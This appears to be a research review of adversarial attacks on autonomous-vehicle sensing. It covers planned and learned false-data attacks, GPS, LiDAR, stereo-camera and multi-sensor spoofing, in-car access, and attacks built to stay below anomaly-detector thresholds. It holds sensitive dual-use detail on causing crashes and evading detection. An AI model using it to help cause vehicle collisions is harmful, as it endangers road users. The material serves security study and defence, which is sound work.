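Suppose a car is holding a measured speed of 10 m/s and is 150 metres from a crossing, so it will arrive in 15 seconds. A lorry will block the crossing between 16 and 18 seconds from now, and a building hides it until the car is too close to brake. The attacker can bias the speed reading by 10%. If the attacker makes the reading too low, the car travels at 11.1 m/s and arrives after 13.5 seconds. If the attacker makes it too high, the car travels at 9.1 m/s, arrives after 16.5 seconds and hits the lorry.

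A greedy attacker judges each false reading by its immediate effect. If the measure of harm is the car's speed, this attacker chooses the low reading, and the car crosses well ahead of the lorry. If the measure is whether the car is colliding at that moment, every choice scores zero until the end, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one to another.

The slower approach also takes time to work. The attacker has to delay the car by at least a second, which takes 100 metres of driving at the lower speed. An attacker who starts 50 metres from the crossing delays the car by only half a second, so it passes safely.

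Greedy choices work in the cruise controller, where low speed readings always shorten the gap. At the crossing, the harmful choice first slows the car, which looks safer by most immediate measures.

### Planning over many steps

Model-predictive control (MPC) is a standard engineering method that predicts the next few seconds, finds the best sequence of inputs, applies only the first, and plans again when new data arrive. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) use it in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* to attack a system that warns a human driver of a collision.

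The warning system uses a Kalman filter to combine camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead. It shows a red light when that vehicle is getting closer and its distance is at most

1.2c + c²/(0.8g)

where c is the closing speed and g is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance the car closes during the driver's 1.2-second reaction time, and the second is the distance it closes while braking. If the vehicle ahead is getting closer but is still further away than this, the light is yellow. Otherwise it is green.

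The attacker falsifies only the camera measurements. They know the filter fully but have to predict future measurements. The plan minimises the sum of the squared perturbations under two conditions. The light must show the attacker's chosen colour during a target period, and it should keep its original colour before then.

Ma and colleagues recorded measurements for two scenarios in CARLA. In the first, a car travelling at 27 m/s approaches one travelling at 17 m/s. The attacker tries to turn the first ten red warnings green, which delays the driver's braking by half a second. Braking then begins 9.58 metres from the vehicle ahead instead of 14.57. The car needs 12.76 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the vehicle.

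In the second scenario, the vehicle ahead is pulling away and another car follows 7 metres behind. The attacker tries to show a red light for 40 steps, or two seconds, so that the driver brakes for no reason and the distracted driver behind hits the car. The table compares the planned attack with a greedy one that always pushes the camera readings to their extremes. "Lead time" is how long the attacker can interfere before the target period.

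| Lead time and attack | Missed red: targets missed (of 10) | Missed red: earlier lights changed | False red: targets missed (of 40) | False red: earlier lights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, planned | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| None, greedy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.25 s, planned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 1.25 s, greedy | 0 | 23 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 s, planned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 58 |
| 5 s, greedy | 0 | 96 | 0 | 98 |

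Without lead time, neither attack meets every target, even though the attacker can report any distance from 0 to 75 metres and any relative speed from −30 to 30 m/s. The filter moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading, so false data take a few steps to work. In the second scenario, three missed steps prevent the collision, but one does not.

The greedy attack hits all its targets once it has some lead time, but it also changes the lights before the target period. How much this weakness matters depends on what the driver can see. In the first scenario, the attack turns yellow lights green, but Ma and colleagues note that many production cars show the driver only the red warning. Drivers of those cars would not notice the difference between the two attacks.

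The attacks above had no separate limit on the size of the perturbation. When the team added one in the first scenario, the planned attack turned all ten target lights green with a limit of 18, four with 16 and none with 14. Most of the perturbation was in the relative speed, so the attacker needed an error of up to 18 m/s when the true closing speed was 10 m/s. A limit set at a small percentage of the true value would rule out an error that large.

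The error has to be so large partly because the genuine radar data pull the estimate back and partly because the attacker insists on a green light. A yellow light would also keep the driver from braking, and producing one takes a much smaller error. Suppose an all-sensor attacker with a 10% budget made the filter's distance estimate 10% too long and its closing speed 10% too low. By the warning formula, the red light would then come on at 19.2 metres instead of 24.8. The driver in the simulation had only 1.8 metres to spare, so the delay would cause a collision.

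This calculation assumes that the filter passes on both errors in full. It may not, because the false distance would fall at 11 m/s while the false closing speed was only 9 m/s, and the filter would compromise between the two.

### Waiting for a vulnerable moment

An attacker may also have to find out in advance when the car is vulnerable. Shen and colleagues studied attacks on the software that a Baidu Apollo self-driving car uses to combine GPS, LiDAR and IMU data into a position estimate. The attacker controls only the GPS position and tries to maximise the estimate's sideways error. The car steers to correct this false deviation and drifts off its line in the opposite direction.

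They first searched for the most damaging false position at each GPS reading in turn, over ten-second stretches of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, the resulting error was too small to take the car off a local road. Five genuine LiDAR positions arrived between each pair of GPS readings and kept correcting the estimate.

In 14% of the stretches, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. At these moments, the filter's uncertainty was high for both its own estimate and the LiDAR positions, so it gave GPS more weight. Once the error was large enough, the filter began to reject the genuine LiDAR positions as outliers, so nothing corrected the false GPS positions.

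The attacker cannot observe the filter's confidence directly. In the team's FusionRipper attack, the attacker therefore begins with a constant offset and watches how the car moves. When the car starts to drift, the attacker increases the offset rapidly. The table shows the success rates on one recorded drive when the attack could last two minutes.

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
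|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recorded drives, the two-stage attack took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. It took about half a minute on average. These figures use the best settings for each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. With settings chosen by a separate profiling method, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

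Shen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the error in the position estimate passed the threshold. They assumed that the car's steering would turn this error into an equal deviation in the car's real position. In a further test that included the effect of the steering, the success rates changed by less than 4%.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The crossing example and the two planned attacks are special cases of one mathematical problem. A Markov decision process describes a car by its possible states s and actions a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less. The driving policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

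A state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a set B(s) for each state, which contains every state that the attacker may report when the true state is s. The policy chooses its action from the reported state ŝ, but the car moves from the true one. If the attacker wants to lower the policy's reward, the worst-case value V of each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

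The false report ŝ appears only inside π, so it affects the outcome by changing the car's action, while the physics still depends on s. The term V(s′) includes all future consequences, including those of later false reports. A greedy attacker leaves this term out.

For a collision, let C(s) be the highest probability of a crash that the attacker can achieve from state s. Then C = 1 in every collision state, C = 0 once the time runs out, and elsewhere

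C(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) C(s′)

One can solve this equation backwards from the end. In the crossing example, the state is the car's distance from the crossing and the time. A car that reaches the crossing between 16 and 18 seconds has C = 1. A car that is 100 metres away after 5 seconds also has C = 1, because reporting a high speed from then on will make it arrive at 16 seconds. A car that is 50 metres away after 10 seconds has C = 0, because no permitted reading can delay it for long enough. An attacker who knows these values can tell which reading to choose at the start, 16.5 seconds before the collision.

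The same equation covers the rest of the threat model. For an attacker who can falsify every sensor, B(s) contains every ŝ with |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ bᵢ. A safe sensor has bᵢ = 0. If the attacker has a limited number of attacks, the state must include how many remain. If readings can be delayed, as in the Split Temporal Adversary, the state must include recent history. If the car uses a Kalman filter, the state must also include the filter's current estimate, because past false readings still affect it.

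If the driving policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action is a false report. Standard methods can solve small problems of this kind exactly. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) does this for a car whose software switches between a few modes, such as keeping its lane, passing, decelerating, parking and being stopped. The attacker wants the car to stop and receives a reward of 1 in that mode, discounted over time to favour an early stop. In each mode, an attempt to force a particular action succeeds with a known probability, and otherwise the car behaves normally.

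Suppose this attacker can push the car from lane keeping into decelerating or parking with equal ease, but can then force a stop with a probability of 0.3 from decelerating and 0.6 from parking. Parking is the better choice, although comparing the first steps alone would not show this. The best attack also depends on the car's normal behaviour. Reporting a small obstacle may stop a cautious car, but as Choi and colleagues point out, a car tuned to keep moving will drive around it. Their preprint sets out the method and includes no driving experiments.

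### Learned attackers

Exact solutions soon become impractical as the number of quantities grows. Dividing each of Fan and colleagues' twenty quantities into just ten levels would give 10²⁰ states. Researchers therefore train a neural network to choose the false readings by trial and error, as in the learned attacks on junction driving described earlier.

Xiao and colleagues compared a trained attacker with FGSM in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The driving policy chose among nine actions based on camera images. The attacker's network received each image and changed each pixel by at most 0.05 or 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned to minimise the driver's total discounted reward, while FGSM treated each image separately.

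The trained attacker lowered the reward more than FGSM did. The team also split the reward into one part for driving forward and another for collisions, which avoids the ambiguity of the parked-car example, and found that the trained attacker caused many more crashes. This fits the argument for looking ahead, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. FGSM takes only one gradient step per image, so a stronger attack on each image might have narrowed the difference.

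Another experiment tested an attacker that calculated a single perturbation from the first images of a drive and added it to every later image. The perturbation could be inaccurate when calculated from ten images, but it worked reasonably well when calculated from 60. Random noise of the same maximum size had little effect. A constant bias can therefore do damage without being recalculated at every step, as long as the attacker has chosen its direction well.

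A learned attacker needs informative rewards, so the choice of goal affects how well it can be trained. If only collisions earn a reward, an untrained attacker may try thousands of false readings without any signal. The policy's own reward gives a signal at every step, but it may lead the attacker to park the car. One compromise is to add small rewards for progress towards a collision, such as a shrinking gap. At the crossing, however, a reward for approaching the lorry's path sooner would favour the wrong speed reading.

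### Path-integral attacks

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, avoid training a network. Their attacker uses a simulator of the system and calculates each move as it is needed. Instead of a fixed perturbation budget, the attacker pays a price for every departure from ordinary noise. If θ is the bias the attacker adds and c is the system's operating cost, the objective is to maximise

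E[∫ (c − (λ/2)‖θ‖²) dt]

The constant λ sets the price. A high λ favours small biases that are hard to detect, and a low one favours damage.

To choose the next bias, the attacker simulates many runs from the current state with ordinary noise and no attack. Each run gets a weight of exp(cost/λ), so the most damaging runs count the most. The attacker then takes the weighted average of the noise at the start of the runs and pushes the system in that direction. This makes accidents that could have happened by chance more likely.

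The weights depend strongly on λ. If one run's cost is 1 unit higher than another's, it gets 2.7 times the weight when λ = 1 and about 22,000 times the weight when λ = 0.1.

Patil and colleagues tried the method on a simulated unicycle that had to reach a target without entering an unsafe area, and on a car that had to stay on a road. They used 10,000 simulated runs for each calculation. Without an attack, none of the 100 test runs in either example ended in the unsafe area or off the road. Under attack, some did, and more did when λ was lower. When the controller planned for the worst attack, it avoided these failures in both examples.

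The attack in these experiments acts through the control commands, so the results don't directly measure the effect of false sensor readings. The operating cost also includes the distance from the goal and the control effort, so an attacker can raise it without causing a crash, much like the attacker who kept the car parked. The method also has trouble with rare events. If the cost counted only collisions and none of the 10,000 simulated runs contained one, all the weights would be equal and the calculation would give the attacker no useful direction.

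## How close demonstrated spoofing comes to these assumptions

The methods above find the most damaging false reading within a budget and assume that the attacker can produce it. Producing it on a real road takes a laser, a radio transmitter, a printed pattern or malicious software. Researchers have used such tools to cause errors far larger than 10%, but have found it much harder to choose the exact error, sustain it, and falsify several sensors at once.

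### Size and precision

A stereo camera estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the images from its two lenses, since closer objects shift more. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to disrupt this matching. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The attack was also feasible in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

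A 10% budget would permit a 20-metre error only for an obstacle at least 200 metres away, and a 5% budget only for one at least 400 metres away. For the 12-metre error, the minimum distances are 120 and 240 metres.

A fixed percentage also doesn't match the way a stereo camera goes wrong. Its distance estimate is the focal length times the spacing of the lenses, divided by the measured shift. If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 700 pixels, that gives

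distance = 84 / shift

with the distance in metres and the shift in pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels. If the software measures one pixel too few, it puts the object at 11.4 metres, which is 14% too far. The same mistake puts an object at 20 metres 31% too far away and one at 40 metres 91% too far. A one-pixel error stays within a 10% budget only for objects closer than about 7.6 metres.

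LiDAR spoofers send laser pulses timed to look like echoes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers replaced nearly all the points within an 80-degree field of view. The paper's own attack targets the position estimate that a vehicle gets by matching successive LiDAR scans. The attacker puts one laser beside the road and knows the vehicle's route and LiDAR model, but has no access to its software.

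The laser creates a false wall. In simulations, the wall moved between 1 and 50 metres from the vehicle over five seconds, or just under a metre between scans at ten scans a second. A much larger jump would fail because the matching software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart. In a real-world test in surroundings with plenty of features to match, this attack disrupted the position estimate, while older spoofing methods had no effect.

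A point that should be 30 metres away can therefore appear as little as 1 metre away, an error of 97%. The attacker controls the shape and movement of the false wall, but has much less control over the resulting position error. This lack of control may not matter if the goal is a crash. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane.

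For the other sensors, the best overview is the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 121 papers on attacks and defences.

| Sensor | Effects of demonstrated attacks | What limits the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | False, missing, misclassified or displaced objects | Lighting, distance, and changes in view as the vehicles move |
| LiDAR | False or missing objects, wrong position | Viewing angle, number of false points, protections in newer sensors |
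| Radar | False, missing or displaced objects | Signal loss with distance, need for precise angles and unbroken signals |
| Satellite positioning | Wrong position or time | Precision often no better than metres |
| IMU | False acceleration or rotation | Need for close range and exact aim, effects of mounting and shielding |

The survey's catalogue contains no attack on wheel-speed sensors, so it doesn't show how precisely an attacker could bias the car's reading of its own speed. In the cruise example, that was the most damaging single reading to falsify.

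The attacker's precision matters because 10% biases in the cruise controller's readings can be dangerous or almost harmless, depending on their directions. An attacker who can cause large errors but cannot choose their direction may do less harm than one who can introduce a smaller, well-controlled bias.

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor precision partly to weather, lighting and sensor noise, and partly to what attackers don't know about the car. They question one attack that uses false GPS signals to distort LiDAR data, because its calculations need the victim's own LiDAR image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

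### Several sensors at once

Attacks on one sensor often fail when the car compares that sensor with others. If a spoofer removes a vehicle from the LiDAR data, for instance, the camera may still detect it. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion.

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on perception, seven of which target sensor fusion. Three of the seven falsify data from a single sensor, as FusionRipper does with GPS, and four coordinate attacks on several sensors. The review attributes this shortage to the cost of the equipment, the difficulty of synchronising it, and the lack of access to commercial fusion software. Such attacks also require expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, which few research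 groups combine.

A single physical object can avoid the synchronisation problem by deceiving every sensor that observes it. The review describes objects designed to interfere with LiDAR, cameras and radar simultaneously. These objects do not affect the car's own speed and acceleration readings.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied how to make a camera and a LiDAR both detect the same nonexistent object. Their attacker stands near the road and uses an infrared projector to create a false car or pedestrian in the camera image, and a second device to add matching points to the LiDAR data. The attacker doesn't need to know how the perception software works, but must estimate how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other so that the false image and points line up.

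Khan and Hasan simulated the results of this attack without building the equipment. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives, pasted a car or pedestrian into each camera image, and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception software detected the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. A detection counted if the software identified the right type of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. Half of the detected pedestrians scored 0.56 or less, close to that threshold.

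Khan and Hasan report no test with the LiDAR points alone, so it is hard to tell how much the false camera image contributed. Their pipeline relies on PointPillars, a detector for LiDAR data. In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues ran PointPillars on LiDAR data alone and injected a false object into KITTI recordings, which added an average of 0.87 false detections per frame. The two measures aren't identical, but the similar figures suggest that the LiDAR points may have caused most of the attack's effect in *Cross-Modal Phantom* too.

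A physical version would be harder. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate that the attacker would have to align the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 30 m/s moves 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. Automotive cameras also have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector needs a lot of power, but too much power saturates the camera and spoils the false image.

Even a perfect version would falsify readings from only two types of sensor. The radar could still show an empty road, and the car's speed and position data would remain genuine.

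### Keeping the attack going

Zhang and colleagues point out that Kalman filters and tracking software can correct a brief error but may follow a sustained one. But sustaining an error is difficult. In one attack on software that predicts other vehicles' paths, the attackers found it much harder to maintain the error for six frames than to cause it in one.

An attack must succeed in at least 90% of frames to earn the survey's top continuity rating. At exactly 90%, if each frame is independent, the chance of six successes in a row is 53%, and the chance of an unbroken run over five seconds at ten frames a second is about 0.5%. Real failures may cluster, and tracking software can bridge short gaps, so these figures probably understate some attacks. Even so, a 90% success rate is far from the mathematical assumption of a false reading at every step.

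A roadside spoofer also has little time. Khan, Islam and Hasan assume an attacker working at a range of roughly 10 to 100 metres. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers those 90 metres in three seconds, but a false speed reading takes about ten seconds to have nearly its full effect on the cruise controller. To spoof the car for longer, the attacker would have to follow it and aim the equipment at it while both vehicles are moving.

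Persistence matters most to an attacker who can cause only small errors, because large errors take less time to affect the car. In the stereo-camera test, half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking, and a car travelling at 40 km/h covers less than 6 metres in that time.

Little is known about attacks that last for days or months. Only 15 of the 48 studies in the 2026 review include real-world testing, and none examines attacks that gradually degrade perception. Khan, Islam and Hasan suggest studying malware that slowly corrupts a LiDAR's calibration. Such malware would come close to the persistent bias in the mathematical models, but the attacker would need access to the car's electronics.

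### Access from inside the car

Malicious software inside the car doesn't have to aim at a moving target or overcome bad weather. Hallyburton and colleagues assume the attacker has compromised one sensor through a malicious update, a remote attack or a supplier. The compromise could be a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip that stays inactive until something triggers it. The attacker can read and alter the sensor's data packets but has no access to the rest of the car and may not know what other sensors it has.

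The data format further restricts the attacker. A LiDAR packet lists a distance for each laser angle, so the attacker can change the distances but not the angles. Adding or dropping too many points, or disturbing the timing, could set off routine checks.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested two of their attacks on the camera-and-LiDAR version of Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. In one, the LiDAR data showed a false object ahead that then rushed towards the car, and Apollo braked hard to avoid it. In the other, the attacker replayed recent LiDAR scans in reverse order, and Apollo drove into a stopped car.

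Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion systems studied depend mainly on LiDAR for distance. Random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels in the camera detections barely affected object tracking, but errors of 0.5 metres in the LiDAR detections degraded it significantly. Half a metre is within a 5% budget for any object more than 10 metres away, so errors within that budget can degrade tracking.

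They also ran their attacks on 36 KITTI scenes, using four designs for combining the sensors. The table gives the share of scenes in which the attack made the car perceive a danger that wasn't there.

| Attack on LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Camera and LiDAR | With disagreement monitor | Separate tracking, then fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Scans in reverse order | 36% | 44% | 17% | 14% |
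| Real object moved closer or farther | 65% | 60% | 35% | 0% |

The last design estimates distances from both the camera and the LiDAR and tracks objects separately with each, so a false LiDAR distance can conflict with the camera's estimate. An attacker who controlled both sensors could remove this protection by making the estimates match. The results also don't count scenes in which the car overlooked a real hazard, although all four designs lost track of more real objects under the last two attacks.

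The attack that moves a real object comes closest of the three to a percentage bias, because it rescales the measured distances to that object. With the same access, an attacker could multiply every distance in the LiDAR data by 1.1. The number of points, their angles and their timing would stay the same, so the data would pass the routine checks.

The road surface could still expose this attack. Stretching the whole scene by 10% also puts the road 10% farther below the sensor, so a LiDAR 1.8 metres above the ground would appear to be 1.98 metres above it. The attacker could avoid this by rescaling only the points on other vehicles.

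An attacker on the car's internal network may be able to reach several sensors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, lists the diagnostic port, internet-connected systems and the supply chain as ways into the network. Their attack, DejaVu, makes the car combine old data from one sensor with current data from another.

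The attacker must be able to disrupt the signals that synchronise the car's clocks, put false timestamps on genuine data, or impersonate a sensor in ROS 2, the messaging system that some driving software uses. The clock protocol has no built-in cryptographic authentication, and ROS 2 doesn't enforce strong authentication by default.

Shahriar and colleagues found that delaying the LiDAR by a single frame reduced a standard score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%, and that delaying the camera by three frames reduced a score for tracking them by 73%. They also demonstrated false timestamps on a testbed with automotive network hardware. In simulations with the Autoware driving software, impersonating a sensor led to collisions and braking for objects that weren't there.

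The delay can be small. At ten frames a second, one frame is 0.1 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 30 m/s travels 3 metres in that time, which is 7.5% of a 40-metre distance and within a 10% budget. But software that combines this old distance with a current camera image may misplace the object or miss it entirely. When Zhang and colleagues delayed LiDAR data by a full second in a test, the fusion software missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

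An attacker who can intercept and inject messages across the network could in principle falsify the data from every sensor connected to it for as long as they have access. Neither study demonstrates this. Hallyburton and colleagues compromise one sensor, and DejaVu delays selected data without biasing every reading.

Inside access also removes the physical reason to assume a small error budget. A roadside laser's limited power restricts the errors it can cause, but an attacker who can write sensor readings directly can set them to any value. If the attacker needs to stay hidden, the car's monitoring software determines how large the errors can be. If not, large errors in just half the sensors can leave the car unable to determine its state. An attacker with enough access might also send false commands to the brakes without spoofing any sensors.

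### The dispute over realism

Hallyburton and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers have extensive control over a car's inputs, which they call "unrealistic". They consider partial access to one sensor a more practical assumption. Evidence from physical spoofing supports them, since even coordinated attacks on two sensors are rare.

Their case for limiting the attacker to a single sensor is weaker for attacks from inside the car. A malicious update could reach every sensor of the same model, and a car may have several. The limit is a reasonable starting point, but the attack routes they describe don't guarantee that only one sensor is affected.

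A defender can also design against an all-sensor attacker while accepting that such an attacker is unrealistic, because a defence proven against it covers every weaker attacker within the same budget. The defender then doesn't have to predict which sensors an attacker will manage to spoof.

This argument is logically sound, but it covers only attacks within the budget. Many demonstrated attacks fall outside it, as the table shows for a 10% budget on distance.

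| Example attack | Error in distance | Covered by a 10% budget? |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR distances multiplied by 1.1 | 10% | Yes |
| Stereo camera places an obstacle at 40 m instead of 20 m | 100% | No |
| False object 30 m ahead on an empty road | No true distance to compare | No |
| Data 0.1 s old, closing at 10 m/s | 1 m | Only at 10 m or more |
| Data 1 s old, closing at 10 m/s | 10 m | Only at 100 m or more |

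The rows for delayed data assume that the perception software still detects the object. In the one-second test by Zhang and colleagues, the software missed the vehicle, so the driving policy would have received no distance. As with false objects, raising the percentage wouldn't help.

A larger budget could cover the stereo-camera example, but it would restrict the car much more. If the budget allowed for an attacker doubling the measured distance, the car in the earlier braking example would need a reading of 85.6 metres instead of 42.8 before it could accelerate, even with a correct speed reading and no attack in progress. Keeping the 10% budget and rejecting distances that suddenly jump by 20 metres would restrict the car less, but an attacker could get past that check by introducing the same error gradually.

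## Anomaly detectors and the attacks they cannot see

A check for sudden jumps in distance is a simple anomaly detector. More elaborate detectors can also miss gradual errors, because they have to tolerate the differences between readings and expected values that ordinary noise causes. An attacker who keeps the errors within that tolerance raises no alarm, so the harm depends on how those errors build up.

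### Predict, compare, score, alarm

Most detectors in control engineering work with residuals. At each time step, a model of the car predicts the next sensor reading from the last estimate of the car's state and the car's commands. The detector subtracts this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, turns the residual into a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

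Suppose the car's estimated speed is 30 m/s and its software has requested an acceleration of 1 m/s². The model predicts 30.1 m/s a tenth of a second later. If the sensor then reports 30.4 m/s, the residual is 0.3 m/s. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much the residuals vary when there is no attack.

The most common score is the chi-squared test, which Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, use to compare attacks. If r is the list of residuals and Σ is their normal covariance, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, the score is

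z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

and the detector raises an alarm when z > α. For a single reading whose residual has standard deviation σ, this is simply z = (r/σ)². If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution, so a designer can calculate the false-alarm rate for any threshold α.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so every threshold produces some false alarms. The table shows the trade-off for a speed sensor that reports ten times a second, with σ = 0.2 m/s.

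| Average time between false alarms | Smallest residual that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.52 m/s |
| 50 seconds | 0.62 m/s |
| 1 hour | 0.84 m/s |
| 1,000 hours | 1.11 m/s |

The right-hand column also shows how much room an attacker has before triggering an alarm. A designer who allows one false alarm every 1,000 hours instead of one every ten seconds gives the attacker about twice as much room.

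Hashemi and colleagues describe a "zero-alarm attack" that can use all the deviation the detector allows. The attacker can read and overwrite every sensor and knows the filter's prediction. At each step, the attacker replaces the genuine reading with the prediction plus any residual that keeps z at or below α. This also removes the sensor noise, which would otherwise trigger an occasional alarm.

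An operator might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped. A "hidden attack" avoids this by triggering alarms exactly as often as noise would. The test records only that z passed the threshold, not by how much, so the attacker can send any value at the time steps when an alarm goes off. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the set of states this attacker could reach is unbounded. A separate rule against extreme readings would limit the values the attacker can send.

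When an attacker controls every reading, how far it can push them undetected depends on how the detector combines them. Suppose there are four readings with independent residuals and a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Four separate tests let the attacker hold every residual at 3.02σ at once. One joint chi-squared test has a threshold of 13.3, which allows 3.64σ in a single reading but only 1.82σ in each of the four. The separate tests therefore impose an l∞ limit on the residuals, while the joint test imposes an l2 limit.

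### Adding up small residuals

The chi-squared test judges each step separately, so it never reacts to a residual that stays just below the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b)

The running total Sₜ starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b allows for normal residuals and must exceed their average size, or the total would climb even without an attack.

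Suppose τ = 5 and there is no noise. A constant residual of b + 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total at each step, so the total reaches 5 after 50 steps and the next step raises the alarm. A constant residual of b adds nothing, so the detector does not raise an alarm however long the attack lasts.

In general, the test stays silent as long as the residuals over every run of N consecutive steps satisfy

Σ |rₜ| ≤ Nb + τ

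The attacker can therefore add an error of b at every step, and can exceed b until the accumulated excess reaches τ. The next table compares the two tests for the same speed sensor, with a chi-squared alarm at 0.62 m/s and a CUSUM with b = 0.25 m/s and τ = 1 m/s. The attacker cancels the noise, so the residuals are exact.

| Residual the attacker produces | Chi-squared alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
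| 0.25 m/s at every step | Never | Never |
| 0.35 m/s at every step | Never | 11th step |
| 0.6 m/s at every step | Never | 3rd step |
| 0.7 m/s once, then zero | Immediately | Never |

Even with both tests in use, an attacker can hold readings 0.25 m/s from the prediction indefinitely without being detected. As with the parked car's position filter, a limit on the residual does not limit the error in the estimate. If the speed filter also moves a fifth of the way towards each reading, readings held 0.25 m/s below the prediction make the estimate 2.5 m/s too low after five seconds. If an error of that size persists in the cruise controller, it eventually removes the entire 10-metre safety margin.

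### When the false readings agree

Other sensors could expose this drift, for example if the measured speed falls while the accelerometer shows no deceleration. But an attacker who controls both sensors can make their readings consistent.

A percentage bias can keep false sensor readings exactly consistent with each other. Suppose a car on a straight road receives every distance, speed and acceleration 10% too low. The measured gap to an obstacle still shrinks at the rate the measured speeds imply, and the measured speed still changes at the rate the measured acceleration implies, so comparing these readings reveals no fault.

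The car can still crash. In the earlier braking example, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but it would now measure its speed as 18 m/s and calculate a stopping distance of 32.4 metres. An obstacle 36 metres away would also appear to be 32.4 metres away, so the car would calculate that it could just stop in time.

Keijzer and Ferrari (2021), in *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles*, work out what an attacker must do to keep false signals consistent when cars follow each other closely. Each car measures its own speed and acceleration, its gap to the car ahead, and their relative speed. It also receives that car's acceleration command by radio. The attacker can alter all of these signals.

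Suppose the attacker adds w to the apparent speed of the car ahead. To leave the residuals unchanged, the error in the gap must grow at the rate w, and the error in the radio message must be

ẇ + τₑẅ

where each dot stands for one rate of change over time and τₑ describes how quickly that car's engine responds. The follower's own speed and acceleration readings can stay genuine. Together, the false signals describe a car that is pulling away normally.

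In a simulation at about 30 km/h, the consistent attack caused a high-speed crash without affecting the detection signal. Steady biases kept below the alarm thresholds also caused a crash, but at a low relative speed. An oscillating error in the relative speed had almost no effect. Keijzer and Ferrari conclude that the consistent attack can do unlimited harm, although it requires perfect knowledge of the vehicle model.

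It also requires an unlimited perturbation budget. At that speed, the simulated cars normally keep a gap of about 7.5 metres. If the apparent speed of the car ahead rises by 0.5 m/s every second, the error in the gap exceeds 10% in less than two seconds.

### The limits of any detector

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, drop the assumption of a particular test. Their detector can be any rule that takes all the readings received so far and decides whether to raise an alarm. A random guess is equally likely to raise one with or without an attack. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than that, and ε-stealthy if, for every detector and at every time,

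P(alarm | attack) − P(alarm | no attack) ≤ ε

If ε = 0.01, a detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm has at most a 6% chance of catching the attack. The definition is demanding because this limit must hold however long the attack lasts. Some earlier definitions allowed evidence to build up slowly, so a detector that ran long enough would eventually catch the attack.

The attack they construct gives the controller readings from an imaginary system. Let s be the difference between the real state and the imaginary one. In a linear system, where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and C describes what the sensors measure, the attacker picks a tiny starting difference s₀ and then uses

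sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ and δₜ = −C sₜ

The imaginary system follows the same physics as the real one, with the same commands and the same noise. The controller steers the imaginary system while the real one drifts away from it.

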